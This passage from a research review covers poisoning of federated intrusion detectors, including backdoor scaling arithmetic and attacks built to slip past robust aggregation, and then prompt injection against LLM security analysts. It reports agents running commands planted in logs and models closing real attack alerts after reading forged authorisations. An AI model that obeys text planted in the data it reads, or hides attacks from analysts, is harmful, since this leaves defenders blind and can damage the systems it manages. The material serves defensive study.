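Here $n$ is the number of participants, and $\eta$ sets how far the server moves the joint model in response to the updates. The server multiplies each participant's change by $\eta/n$, so the attacker multiplies theirs by $n/\eta$ beforehand and the two factors cancel. If the honest participants send models close to $G$, the new joint model is approximately $X$.

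With ten equal participants and plain averaging, $\gamma$ is 10. Suppose one parameter of the joint model is 0.34 and the attacker wants it to be 0.50. The attacker submits 0.34 + 10 × 0.16 = 1.94. If the other nine send back 0.34, the average is (9 × 0.34 + 1.94) / 10 = 0.50. If they are still learning and send 0.33, the average is 0.491. The attack therefore works best late in training, when honest updates have become small and largely cancel out.

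Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on image recognition and next-word prediction, not on intrusion detection. If the server selected an attacker for a single round, the backdoor could work every time it was triggered immediately after that round. The arithmetic is the same for any model whose parameters the server averages. In the household system, one malicious gateway could therefore attempt what took infected devices in 25 homes, provided the aggregator accepted its oversized update. The attack depends on the size of that update, so a server can weaken it by limiting how much any one participant may change the model. This kind of scaling does not work on a voting forest, but its server has to limit how many trees each member may submit.

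### Why overall accuracy hides a targeted attack

Researchers and operators often judge a detector by its accuracy, the share of all test flows it classifies correctly. In an invented example, a test set contains 100,000 flows, and an attacker has taught the detector to ignore password guessing.

| Kind of traffic | Flows in the test | Correct before the attack | Correct after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
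| Harmless | 90,000 | 89,700 | 89,700 |
| Floods | 9,800 | 9,700 | 9,700 |
| Password guessing | 200 | 190 | 4 |
| All | 100,000 | 99,590 | 99,404 |

Accuracy falls from 99.59% to 99.40%, which could easily be chance variation between training runs. Recall for password guessing, the share of those flows that the detector catches, falls from 95% to 2%. Overall accuracy is the average of the recall for each class, weighted by the size of the class:

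$$A = \sum_c s_c\, r_c,$$

where $s_c$ is the share of test flows in class $c$ and $r_c$ is the recall for that class. An attacker who blinds the detector to a class can lower accuracy by at most $s_c$, here 0.2 percentage points. Rare attacks are the easiest to hide in this way, and they can include the most damaging ones, since a thief may need only one connection to copy a database.

Tests of the defence in *WeiDetect* showed a similar gap between recall for one class and an overall score. The defence improved recall for the attacked class by up to 70%, but improved the overall F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, by only 1 to 14%. Someone who looked only at the F1 score would have underestimated both the attack and the defence.

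The results in *BRFID* have the same limitation. It flipped labels at random across every class, so overall accuracy was a reasonable measure of that attack. Overall accuracy wouldn't show whether a participant that relabelled just one rare type of attack had succeeded. That participant's trees would also stay accurate on everything else, so they wouldn't have the low accuracy that exposed the random flipper.

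Recall by class exposes label flipping but can miss a backdoor, because the detector still catches ordinary password guessing and the test set contains no password guessing that carries the attacker's trigger. Spelter and colleagues therefore search for the trigger by changing one feature at a time and finding the smallest change that makes the detector classify attack flows as benign. Clean models have weak spots too, so they repeat the search on a reference model trained on a small set of trusted data and rank the features by how much the two models differ. The real trigger ranked first by a wide margin in one test and second in another, narrowly behind a feature that nobody had poisoned. A federation would also have the problem of finding trusted data that represent every member's traffic.

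### How far the experiments can be trusted

The federations in these experiments were small, with three members in one case and ten in another. This is fairly realistic, since organisations that train together are usually few, as Busnel and Lavaur note, and a federation of ten banks is plausible. The way researchers divide the data is less realistic. They normally split one recording among imaginary members, so all members share the same network design, measuring tools and labelling rules. Real organisations differ in all of these. Those differences could hide a malicious update among honest ones that also look unusual, or could prevent a planted backdoor from working at other sites.

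The datasets are old for network traffic data. UNSW-NB15 dates from 2015, CICIDS2017 from 2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from 2018. They also contain errors. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined CICIDS2017 in 2021 and found faults in how its makers had generated the traffic, divided it into flows and labelled it. To correct these faults, they rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the original records. A study that poisons such a dataset by flipping 1% of its labels may therefore add far fewer errors than the dataset already contained.

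An accuracy of 99.96% with almost no false positives, as in *BRFID*, is also a reason for caution, because few live networks are so easy to classify. Muallem and colleagues themselves cite research showing that benchmarks tend to be cleaner and more stable than the networks where detectors are deployed. Easy data can bias a poisoning experiment in either direction. It can make the joint detector look robust, because honest members rarely make mistakes that an attacker could exploit. But if a single feature almost decides the classification, a trigger that alters this feature may work better than it would elsewhere.

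*Federated Learning in Adversarial Environments* (2024) ran poisoning tests on a physical network of Raspberry Pi and Nvidia Jetson computers, small machines of the kind that could monitor a building or a factory. It found that the joint detector remained vulnerable. The tests show that the training works on cheap devices with ordinary connections. But because the researchers played the attacker, the tests don't show whether an outsider could get into such a federation or learn enough about it to plant a working backdoor.

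Nguyen, Nowroozi, Muallem and their colleagues also attacked federations they had set up themselves, and none describes an attack on a joint detector protecting a real network. Antivirus companies, by contrast, found hundreds of crafted files in their own systems. Joint training of intrusion detectors is still mainly a research subject, so attackers have had few targets. An absence of reported attacks would still be weak evidence of safety, because a well-made backdoor leaves the detector's measured accuracy unchanged, so its operators would have little reason to look for one.

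## Aggregation rules that limit the influence of a bad participant

A server that averages its members' models gives each member unlimited influence, as in the earlier example of the small site that sent 50 instead of 1.0. The server can instead use a "Byzantine-robust" aggregation rule, which still gives a sensible result when some updates are false. These rules use only the updates, not anyone's traffic. False updates are hard to identify because they can look ordinary, and honest updates can also look strange.

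### Medians and trimmed means

In 2018, Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed two simple rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Both rules treat each model parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle one of the values that the $K$ participants sent for parameter $j$:

$$w_j = \operatorname{median}\left(w_j^1, \dots, w_j^K\right).$$

The trimmed mean sorts these values from the smallest, $w_j^{(1)}$, to the largest, $w_j^{(K)}$. It drops $b$ values at each end and averages the rest:

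$$w_j = \frac{1}{K-2b} \sum_{k=b+1}^{K-b} w_j^{(k)}.$$

Suppose nine sites send 1 and one sends −9. The mean is (9 − 9)/10 = 0, so the one site cancels out the other nine. The median and the trimmed mean with $b = 1$ are both still 1, and would be even if the attacker sent −9,000.

If fewer than half of the participants are malicious, the median lies between the smallest and the largest honest value. The same is true of the trimmed mean if $b$ is at least the number of malicious participants, but the server has to guess that number.

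*StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) tests both rules at the limit by training a model to recognise handwritten digits with ten participants, some of whom reversed their updates. With four malicious participants, accuracy stayed near 99% under both rules, but also under plain averaging. If six participants send an update $g$ and four send $-g$, the average is $0.2g$, which is smaller than $g$ but points in the same direction. With five malicious participants, accuracy under both rules fell to 10%, the same as random guessing. The experiment therefore shows where the two rules fail, but not that they help when fewer participants are malicious.

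### Krum

A rule that treats each parameter separately can combine values from many participants into a model that none of them trained. Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), avoids this by choosing one participant's whole update. If $u_k$ is the update from participant $k$ and the server expects at most $f$ malicious participants, Krum gives each update the score

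$$s(k) = \sum_{i \in N_k} \lVert u_k - u_i \rVert^2,$$

where $N_k$ contains the $K - f - 2$ other updates closest to $u_k$. The server adopts the update with the lowest score, which is the one with the closest neighbours.

Krum's guarantee requires $K > 2f + 2$, so a group of ten can tolerate at most three malicious participants. The guarantee also assumes that honest updates differ only by chance and that these differences are small compared with the update itself. Multi-Krum, a common variant, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, so it discards less of the honest participants' work.

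### Values inside the honest range

The attacker who sent −9 was easy to ignore because the honest sites agreed. Suppose instead that five honest sites send 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, and two attackers each send 0.2. In order, the seven values are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8. The attackers have lowered the median from 1.0 to 0.6 without sending a value outside the honest range.

| Rule | Nine sites send 1, one sends −9 | Five honest sites, two attackers send 0.2 |
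|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 1 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.77 |
| Median | 1 | 0.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | 0.6 |
| Krum | 1 | 0.2 |

The trimmed mean in the last column drops two values at each end. Plain averaging comes closest to the correct value, and Krum does worst. With $K = 7$ and $f = 2$, Krum compares each update with its three closest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest score. An update of 0.2 has two identical neighbours and one at a distance of 0.4, which gives a score of 0.16. The correct value, 1.0, scores 0.96. Krum therefore selects the attackers' value, even though the group meets Krum's condition.

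A better formula could not fully solve this problem, because the server's only information about the attack is that up to two of the seven values are false. The honest mean is 1.0 if the attackers sent two of the 0.2s, but 0.44 if they sent 1.4 and 1.8. The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so whatever value it computes will be wrong by at least 0.28 in one of them.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved a general version of this in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022). Let $\delta$ be the malicious share of participants and $\zeta^2$ the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own mean. For any training method, there are cases in which the final model has an expected squared error of at least

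$$c\,\delta\,\zeta^2,$$

where $c$ is a constant and the error is the length of the remaining gradient, which would be zero in a perfectly trained model. More rounds of training do not remove this error. In the example with seven sites, $\delta\zeta^2$ is about 0.09, close to the square of 0.28.

Yin and colleagues showed that when all sites have the same kind of traffic, some error is still unavoidable, but it shrinks as the sites gather more data. It halves when each site has four times as much data.

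Organisations that share a detector rarely have the same kind of traffic. A hospital's scanners and a bank's payment system produce different connections and attract different attacks, so $\zeta^2$ is large. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues report that uneven data make poisoning easier and weaken robust aggregation.

Robust rules can also remove knowledge the members wanted to share. Suppose only one of ten organisations has seen a new attack, and its update raises a parameter by 1 so that the detector recognises it. The other nine leave the parameter unchanged. The mean passes on a change of 0.1, which can build up over several rounds. The median passes on nothing, because the server has no way to distinguish this organisation's unusual update from one sent by an attacker, such as the −9 in the earlier example.

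### Checking updates against trusted data

The server can distinguish the two if it has some reliable data of its own. FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues published in 2021, gives the server a small, clean "root" dataset. In each round the server trains on it as if it were a participant and obtains its own update, $u_0$. It then scores every other update by how closely its direction matches:

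$$T_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{u_k \cdot u_0}{\lVert u_k \rVert\, \lVert u_0 \rVert}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An update that points away from the server's gets a score of zero. The server scales the others to the length of its own update and takes a weighted average:

$$u = \frac{1}{\sum_k T_k} \sum_k T_k\, \frac{\lVert u_0 \rVert}{\lVert u_k \rVert}\, u_k.$$

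The scaling stops the model replacement attack described earlier, in which a participant multiplies its update to outweigh all the others. But the method offers little protection for parameters that the server's data carry no information about. In an invented model with two parameters, the server's update is (1, 0). An honest site sends (0.8, 0.6) and gets a score of 0.8. An attacker sends (0.6, −0.8) and gets 0.6. The weighted average is (0.71, 0), so the attacker has erased what the honest site learned about the second parameter. Another honest site that had learned only about that parameter and sent (0, 1) would get a score of zero, and its update would be ignored.

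FLTrust therefore depends heavily on its root data. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) tested it on shopping records, using root datasets that overrepresented some classes. Accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as they raised their measure of this bias from 0.1 to 0.7.

They also object that federated learning is meant to avoid keeping data on the server. This objection is weaker for a security group, because its members could agree to contribute some recordings. Finding trusted recordings that represent every member is harder, as it is in the search for backdoor triggers.

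### Attacks designed to pass the filters

Researchers soon found systematic ways to choose false values within the honest range. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg had the attackers estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values for each parameter, using the data of the participants they controlled. All of them then submitted

$$\mu_j - z\,\sigma_j.$$

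They chose $z$ so that some honest participants would probably be further from the mean than the attackers. If the attackers in the seven-site example had sent 0.6 instead of 0.2, the median would still have been 0.6, but their value would have been only 0.7 standard deviations below the honest mean. An error this small does little harm in one round, but the attackers repeat it for every parameter in every round.

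In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2020), Fang, Cao and colleagues tailored attacks to the server's aggregation rule. Against Krum, the attackers look for the most harmful update that Krum would still select and submit near-copies of it so that it has close neighbours. Against the median and the trimmed mean, they work out which way the honest participants would move each parameter and send values just beyond the honest range in the opposite direction. The strongest version requires the attackers to know the rule and the honest participants' updates.

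Both attacks also require the malicious participants to coordinate. Mouri and colleagues designed XFED to work without any communication. Each infected machine first trains honestly, then shifts its result in the opposite direction. To decide how far it can go without standing out, it looks at the joint models that the server has sent out so far. For each parameter, it calculates the median change from one round to the next and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from that median. The size of the shift is

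$$\mu = \lVert \text{median} + \lambda \cdot \text{MAD} \rVert,$$

with $\lambda = 4$ in most of the experiments. If a single parameter has changed by 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 in successive rounds, the median is 0.10 and the MAD is 0.01, so the attacker shifts it by 0.14. The machines need not exchange messages, presumably because honest results resemble one another and so do their reversals.

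The next table shows how many percentage points the three attacks lowered accuracy by on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. Ten of the 50 participants were malicious.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack | Loss under Baruch's attack | Loss under Fang's attack | Loss under XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.5% | 38.9 | 72.2 | 76.5 |
| Median | 82.4% | 18.8 | 34.6 | 26.1 |
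| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 38.6 | 52.4 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 81.6% | 22.4 | 12.6 | 21.9 |
| FLTrust | 80.2% | 8.7 | not tested | 8.8 |

A loss of 76.5 points leaves accuracy at 10%, the same as guessing. All four robust rules reduced the damage from XFED, but only FLTrust kept it small. Some newer defences did much worse. With FLAME, which groups similar updates and limits their size, accuracy fell by 67.5 points. On handwritten digits, XFED broke FLAME and four other defences when only 5% of participants were malicious.

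Against the rules in the table, one of the older attacks did about as much damage as XFED or more, although Mouri and colleagues claim that XFED outperforms existing attacks in almost all cases. XFED's advantage is that its attackers need to know very little. The comparison also deserves some caution, because two of the paper's other experiments list the same losses, to two decimal places, for several rival attacks, even though the two experiments had different accuracies without an attack.

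The attackers in these tests tried to ruin the whole model, but an intruder would more likely want a backdoor or a blind spot for one kind of traffic.

### Newer defences against changing attackers

Malicious participants can also behave honestly for a while to gain trust. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to counter attackers who decide in each round whether to poison. The server must know at least two participants that are certainly honest. It reduces each update to two numbers with principal component analysis, the method behind the traffic detector described earlier, and groups updates that lie close together, using the distances between the known honest participants to set the threshold. The server keeps the group that contains those participants or lies nearest to them. A small neural network then generates artificial points around the edge of this group so that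 honest updates a little further out can join it. The server averages the real updates in the group, giving each equal weight so that nobody can gain influence by claiming to have more data.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants. The table gives the accuracy under Baruch's attack with two and with twelve malicious participants.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | 2 of 20 malicious | 12 of 20 malicious |
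|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0% | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 16.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2% | 36.2% | 16.7% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 17.2% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 20.2% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.7% |

With two attackers, the median and the trimmed mean did slightly worse than plain averaging, as expected when attackers coordinate and stay within the range of honest values. The median also lost 20 points when nobody attacked, compared with about four in the experiments by Mouri and colleagues. The two studies' results differ even more for FLTrust. It lost 9 points in one study with a fifth of the participants malicious, and 24 points in the other with a tenth, under the same attack on the same pictures. The studies used different neural networks and numbers of participants, so an operator cannot assume that either result will hold for another system.

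EnCAgg's result with a malicious majority depends on the known honest participants, because without them there would be no way to tell which group to keep. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defence and hides the harmful change in directions that the two numbers do not capture. Accuracy was 94.7% with 60% of participants malicious, compared with 97.5% with 10%. Removing the generated points lowered performance by only about 0.1 points in a test on news recommendations.

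The weak point for a security group is the need to be certain that the two reference members can be trusted. The group may know that a hospital is genuine without knowing whether someone has broken into its network. If an attacker controls one of the reference members, the server compares everyone else's updates with a false one.

StratFL, the defence that Twarakavi and Nadendla propose, also targets patient attackers but judges participants by how well their models perform. After each round, the server tests every participant's model on 1,000 private examples. A model passes if its error is at least 1% smaller than the previous joint model's. The server lowers the weight of participants that keep failing over a window of five rounds. As printed, the formula assigns a higher probability of being compromised to participants whose models improve, which is presumably a sign error.

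On handwritten digits, StratFL stayed above 99% accuracy with seven of ten participants malicious. The paper claims similar protection on CIFAR-10 in its conclusion, but also reports that every method lost accuracy on that dataset as the malicious share grew. The paper also assumes that only a compromised participant can return a worse model. That may be nearly true when participants hold random samples of the same pictures, as they did in these experiments. But an honest hospital that trains on a week of unusual traffic could also return a worse model and be mistaken for a compromised participant.

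### WeiDetect, a defence built for intrusion detection

Most of these experiments used pictures, but *WeiDetect* used network traffic, divided very unevenly among 20 participants, three of them malicious. The server calculates each submitted model's F1 score on a validation set. It fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve often used to model failures, to the scores. It then averages only a fixed number of models, those that rank highest on the cumulative curve.

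The Weibull curve appears to be unnecessary. It is cumulative, so it never falls as the F1 score rises, and the models that rank highest on it are those with the highest F1 scores. The defence as described therefore keeps the models that do best on the validation set.

This worked well in the tests. In the main attack, the malicious participants slightly altered the features of their examples from one class so that training on them would mislead the model. When they altered 10% of these examples in the CIC-Darknet2020 dataset, recall for that class fell from 76.1% to 3.6% under plain averaging, but WeiDetect kept it at 74.6%. When they altered half, recall under WeiDetect was still 67.6%, whereas under Krum and Multi-Krum it had dropped to zero at 30%. The paper attributes the failure of Krum and Multi-Krum to the uneven data, which made honest updates look like outliers.

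When half of the labels in the attacked class were flipped on the same dataset, WeiDetect kept recall for that class at 73.0%, while recall with every other defence fell to zero. WeiDetect's F1 score was 88.7%, compared with 76.7% for the best of the other defences.

On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the differences in F1 were small, and other methods sometimes scored higher than WeiDetect. In one test, FLAME scored 94.8% and WeiDetect 93.4%. WeiDetect had better recall for the attacked class, at over 90% in most of the single-class tests. But it needed at least 90% of its validation set to beat the other methods on this dataset, whereas 10 to 30% was enough in most tests on the other dataset.

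The tests on these two datasets did not measure how often the models mistook hostile traffic for harmless traffic, which is the error that matters most to an intruder. The four classes in CIC-Darknet2020 record whether traffic passed through Tor or a virtual private network, not whether it was hostile. The eight classes that the researchers kept from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are all attacks, so the models trained on them learned to tell one kind of attack from another.

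The simulated attackers could change their training data but not the finished model, and they did not adapt to the defence. The validation set would be an obvious target for an attacker who did adapt, because it contains only examples that a model had already classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. The attacker could submit a model that handles these easy cases well but misses a rare or difficult attack. A model with a backdoor would also pass, just as it would pass a test of recall by class.

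### How many participants an attacker can control

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that such experiments assume far too many malicious participants. They were thinking mainly of services such as keyboard prediction, which train on huge numbers of phones. Controlling 20% of a million phones means compromising 200,000. They considered malicious shares well below 1% more realistic and concluded that plain averaging is already quite robust at that level.

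Mouri and colleagues reject this conclusion. They point out that malware can infect many phones without central coordination, and they show that XFED can do damage with 5% of participants. But 5% of a million phones is still 50,000, and the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could compromise that many.

They agree with Shejwalkar and colleagues that coordinated attacks are unrealistic when the participants are organisations, because an attacker would have to break into several well-guarded networks. Yet most of their experiments simulate 40 to 100 organisations with a fifth of them compromised. A flaw in the training software that all members run would better explain how 20 companies in a group of 100 came to send false updates than malware spreading silently through phones.

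The argument about numbers fails for a small group of security organisations, because a single break-in gives the attacker a large share of the group. The table shows this share and the number of malicious members that the guarantees of Krum and the median allow.

| Members | Share of one member | Krum tolerates | Median tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 20% | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10% | 3 | 4 |
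| 20 | 5% | 8 | 9 |

The argument about difficulty is stronger. Breaking into a bank and altering its training software unnoticed is harder than infecting a phone. But organisations train an intrusion detector because they expect break-ins, and an intruder who has got into one of them has a strong reason to stop the detector from noticing attacks. It is therefore reasonable to plan for one compromised member in ten. Three or four at once are much less likely, unless all members depend on the same supplier.

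A server that uses only some of its participants in each round can exceed these limits by chance. In the experiments in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020), the server selected five of 50 participants in each of 200 rounds, and usually five of the 50 were malicious. With those numbers, the chance that at least three of the five selected are malicious is about 0.5% per round, or about 60% for at least one such round in 200. The median offers no guarantee in such a round. A small group can avoid the problem by including every member in every round.

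Attackers can improve these odds by being available more often. Tolpegin and colleagues found that poisoning had the greatest effect late in training and when malicious participants were selected often. The model could recover if the poisoning stopped early.

### Fake participants

An attacker who cannot compromise enough real participants may be able to add false ones. To reach a share $s$ in a federation with $h$ honest participants, the attacker needs

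$$x = \frac{s\,h}{1-s}$$

fakes. With a million honest phones, a 20% share takes 250,000 fakes, which the attacker can run as simulated phones on rented computers. With eight honest organisations, it takes two.

Cao and Gong described such an attack in *MPAF* (2022). All the fakes push the joint model towards another model that the attacker has chosen. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Mouri and colleagues, with fakes making up 20% of participants, MPAF lowered accuracy to the level of guessing under plain averaging, but by only 9 points under the median. PoisonedFL, which Xie, Fang and Gong published in 2025, makes the fakes push in a consistent direction over many rounds. It lowered accuracy by 38 points under the median but by only 3.5 under Multi-Krum.

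The FoolsGold defence targets fake participants by giving less weight to those whose updates resemble one another. It lost 52 points to MPAF in the same experiment. Mouri and colleagues also found it unreliable as the number of attackers changed. On handwritten digits, it did badly against a few attackers, better against more, and worse again when they made up a large share of participants.

Checking who may join is a more direct remedy. A phone service can require proof that an update comes from a genuine device, although an infected phone would pass this check. A group of organisations can ask for contracts and references, and can count a company and its subsidiaries as one member. These requirements make fake members harder to create, but they also keep the group small, and Krum has no guarantee against even one attacker in a group of four or fewer.

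## Language-model security analysts that read logs written by attackers

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's security alerts and decides which ones need action. Its analysts cannot investigate every alert thoroughly, and some now use large language models to help. A model can sort alerts into harmless and malicious, summarise an incident from many log lines, or recommend a response, such as blocking an address.

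The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes how 45 analysts at one organisation used GPT-4 over ten months. They asked it 3,090 questions, 31% of which were about understanding commands. The analysts mostly wanted help making sense of evidence and did not hand important decisions to the model. But an analyst who gets a wrong explanation may still make the wrong decision.

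### Why attackers write part of the log

When a browser requests a page, it sends the web address and a "user agent", a line of text that identifies the browser. The server usually logs both. An attacker can put any text in either field, or in the user name of a login attempt, the domain name in a lookup or the contents of a web form. The server adds only a few details, such as the time.

A simple program such as Fail2Ban only matches patterns in log lines. A language model also processes the meaning of the words, so an attacker can try to mislead it by replacing a user name such as "oracle" with a sentence claiming that the login was authorised.

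Attackers can manipulate a language model that reads security logs through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the model reads so that it treats the text as an instruction or a trusted comment. Attackers who put the text on a web page have to wait until somebody's model opens the page. They avoid that wait with security logs, because defenders record suspicious requests on purpose. One request can contain both an attack and a false explanation of it. Unlike the forged scans that got Tor relays reported, the log entry is accurate, because the attacker did send that text.

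The model receives its operator's instructions and the log as one sequence of text. Tags can mark where the log begins and ends, but the model still has to infer which sentences to follow from their meaning.

### The Watchtower experiments

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often text planted in logs manipulates a language-model analyst. They generated artificial logs of common attacks, such as password guessing and attempts to insert database commands through a web form. They added a sentence or marker to one field the attacker controls in each malicious log, and gave the logs to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

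The tests used four kinds of text. The first was a direct order for the model to ignore its instructions. The second was falsely attributed to someone in authority, such as a security administrator who had supposedly already approved the entry. The third imitated trusted formatting, for example with a fake end to the log followed by a fake official verdict. The fourth was an instruction made to look like encoded data.

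The model had three tasks: labelling logs, summarising them and recommending a response. The researchers also compared four levels of defence. With no defence, the model received the log fields as plain text. With "marked fields", the researchers put each field between tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The other two defences also marked the fields, but one added a filter that removed likely injection phrases and the other restricted the model's output to a few fixed answers.

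Four kinds of text, three tasks and four defences make 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious and 80 harmless logs. The table shows how often the two most successful kinds worked, and the average over all four kinds and all three tasks.

| Defence | Labels: false authority | Labels: imitated formatting | Summaries: false authority | Summaries: imitated formatting | Advice: false authority | Advice: imitated formatting | Average, all texts |
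|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% | 34% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Marked fields | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% | 11% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Marked fields and filter | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% | 21% | 8% | 13.2% |
| Marked fields and fixed answers | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% | 20% | 10% | 11.8% |

Direct orders never made the model label a malicious log as benign, and they worked in at most 15% of cases in the other tasks. The fake encoded text never worked, which makes it a useful control. The model could recognise these attacks when the added text had no effect, so the 68% in the first row is very probably due to the false claim of authority.

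The averages make the defences look better than they are, because they include the two kinds of text that hardly worked. An attacker who used the best text for each task would have succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, 30% with fixed answers and 26% with the filter. The difference between the two defences is too small to be sure that the filter is better. The researchers did not test them together.

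Fixed answers did worse than marked fields alone against false authority in the labelling task (33% compared with 15%). Pandey and Bhujang note that restricting the output can't stop the model from reading the false claim first. That explains why the defence doesn't help, but it doesn't explain why it seems to do harm. They also refer to a choice between two labels, although their description of the method lists three.

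### Why summaries fared worst

An attacker has more ways to influence a model that summarises a log than one that labels it, because summarising requires choosing which facts to include and how certain to sound, rather than answering a single question. A forged verdict in the log is particularly effective because it looks like a conclusion the model can simply repeat. In one case, the log contained an obvious attack on a database, but the model's summary described routine application traffic.

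The researchers also judged summaries by a broader standard than labels. A label counted as a failure only if the model called a malicious log benign, but a summary also failed if it omitted the attack. This difference accounts for part of the gap between the two tasks. In the undefended test with imitated formatting, 96% of summaries failed, but the researchers counted none that explicitly labelled the log benign. That count is hard to reconcile with the summary of the database attack, which contains the word "benign". If the count is right, a program that searched summaries for that word would have missed nearly all of the failures.

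Advice failed less often, but a failure there meant that the model recommended doing nothing about a real attack.

The logs were synthetic, and the published results cover only the malicious ones, so they don't show whether a defence worked partly by making the model suspicious of everything. A bigger limitation is that the study used GPT-4o-mini, which dates from July 2024 and was old by the time the study appeared in May 2026. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) compares how well models sort alerts, with GPT-4o-mini as the lightweight model, and reports that GPT-5 was much better, with almost no mistakes on false alarms. But nobody had tampered with those alerts, so the comparison doesn't show how GPT-5 would have handled false claims of authority.

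Results on prompt injection also go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, based on earlier publications, predicted that direct orders would hide 92% of malicious logs from an undefended classifier, but the real figure was zero.

### Planted commands and newer models

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models in April 2026, including some released that year. The models acted as assistants that investigate faults in cloud systems and can run commands to fix them. Shah planted 32 texts in logs and error reports, most of them disguised as normal repair instructions, and tried each one five times. The software intercepted every command, so nothing was damaged.

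The table shows five of the models. The last two columns count any dangerous command, including ones the model came up with itself.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Same, when told only to report | Any dangerous command, planted logs | Any dangerous command, harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
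| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on logs with planted text, so most of those commands may have had nothing to do with the attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it did run other dangerous commands, and only when the logs contained planted text. It also flagged the text as suspicious in 72% of trials, so a model can notice an attack and still be influenced by it.

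Microsoft's commercial filter detected one of the 32 texts and Google's detected none, although both caught the same texts outside a log. According to Shah, timestamps and service names make a planted instruction look like normal operational text. Removing the model's ability to run commands is more reliable, but it protects only against harmful commands. The model can still give an analyst a false account of what happened.

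Attackers can also deliberately provoke harmful actions from agents that can change systems. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which crafted requests left misleading records in the monitoring data, leading agents that managed groups of servers to compromise those servers. Cleaning the data in a way that accounted for its structure blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work.

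### Cover stories against Gemini 4

The most recent test, in Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), used Google's Gemini 4 and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to sort alerts from a simulated company with 200 employees and dozens of log sources. The models could close an alert as harmless or leave it for an analyst.

Both models made serious mistakes even when no attacker was manipulating them. In one two-day simulation, they cut false positives from about 33 a day to about 3. But Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected, and flash-lite did so for 17, so no analyst would have seen those attacks.

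Plain instructions in the logs caused flash-lite to close only one more case and Gemini 4 to close no more. Direct orders also failed in the Watchtower experiments. Canale then used another language model as the attacker. It wrote text for fields an intruder could control, checked whether the analyst closed the alert, and tried again. The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a claim that engineers had authorised an unusual program for an urgent repair.

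Among cases that flash-lite had not already closed by itself, the attacker succeeded in 22% on the first attempt and in 56% within eight attempts. Against Gemini 4, it succeeded in 17% on the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that rate. The 17% represents about 4 of 24 cases, so the true rate could be quite different. The attacker also learned the verdict after every attempt, an advantage that real intruders usually lack.

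A false explanation in a log, such as a claim that a repair was authorised, is harder to filter than an instruction to the model because legitimate logs contain similar explanations. Telling the model to treat every field as data doesn't solve this, since the false claim is data. The model would have to check the claim elsewhere, for example in the engineers' own list of repairs.

Canale got better results by limiting what the model could decide. A fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. With these limits and better sorting of the evidence beforehand, 25 of the 127 attacks detected in three simulations depended on Gemini 4's verdict, and the model hid none of them. When an attacker wrote cover stories for seven of them, the attempt failed because each attack set off another alert that the attacker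 couldn't influence. In three new simulations, however, the model hid four attacks.

Further training can make such a model worse. Canale trained a small open model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing a real attack. Sending an alert to an analyst earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing if it was not. For an alert that is an attack with probability $p$, closing it earns more on average when

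$$(1-p) - p > 0.5\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p < 0.4.$$

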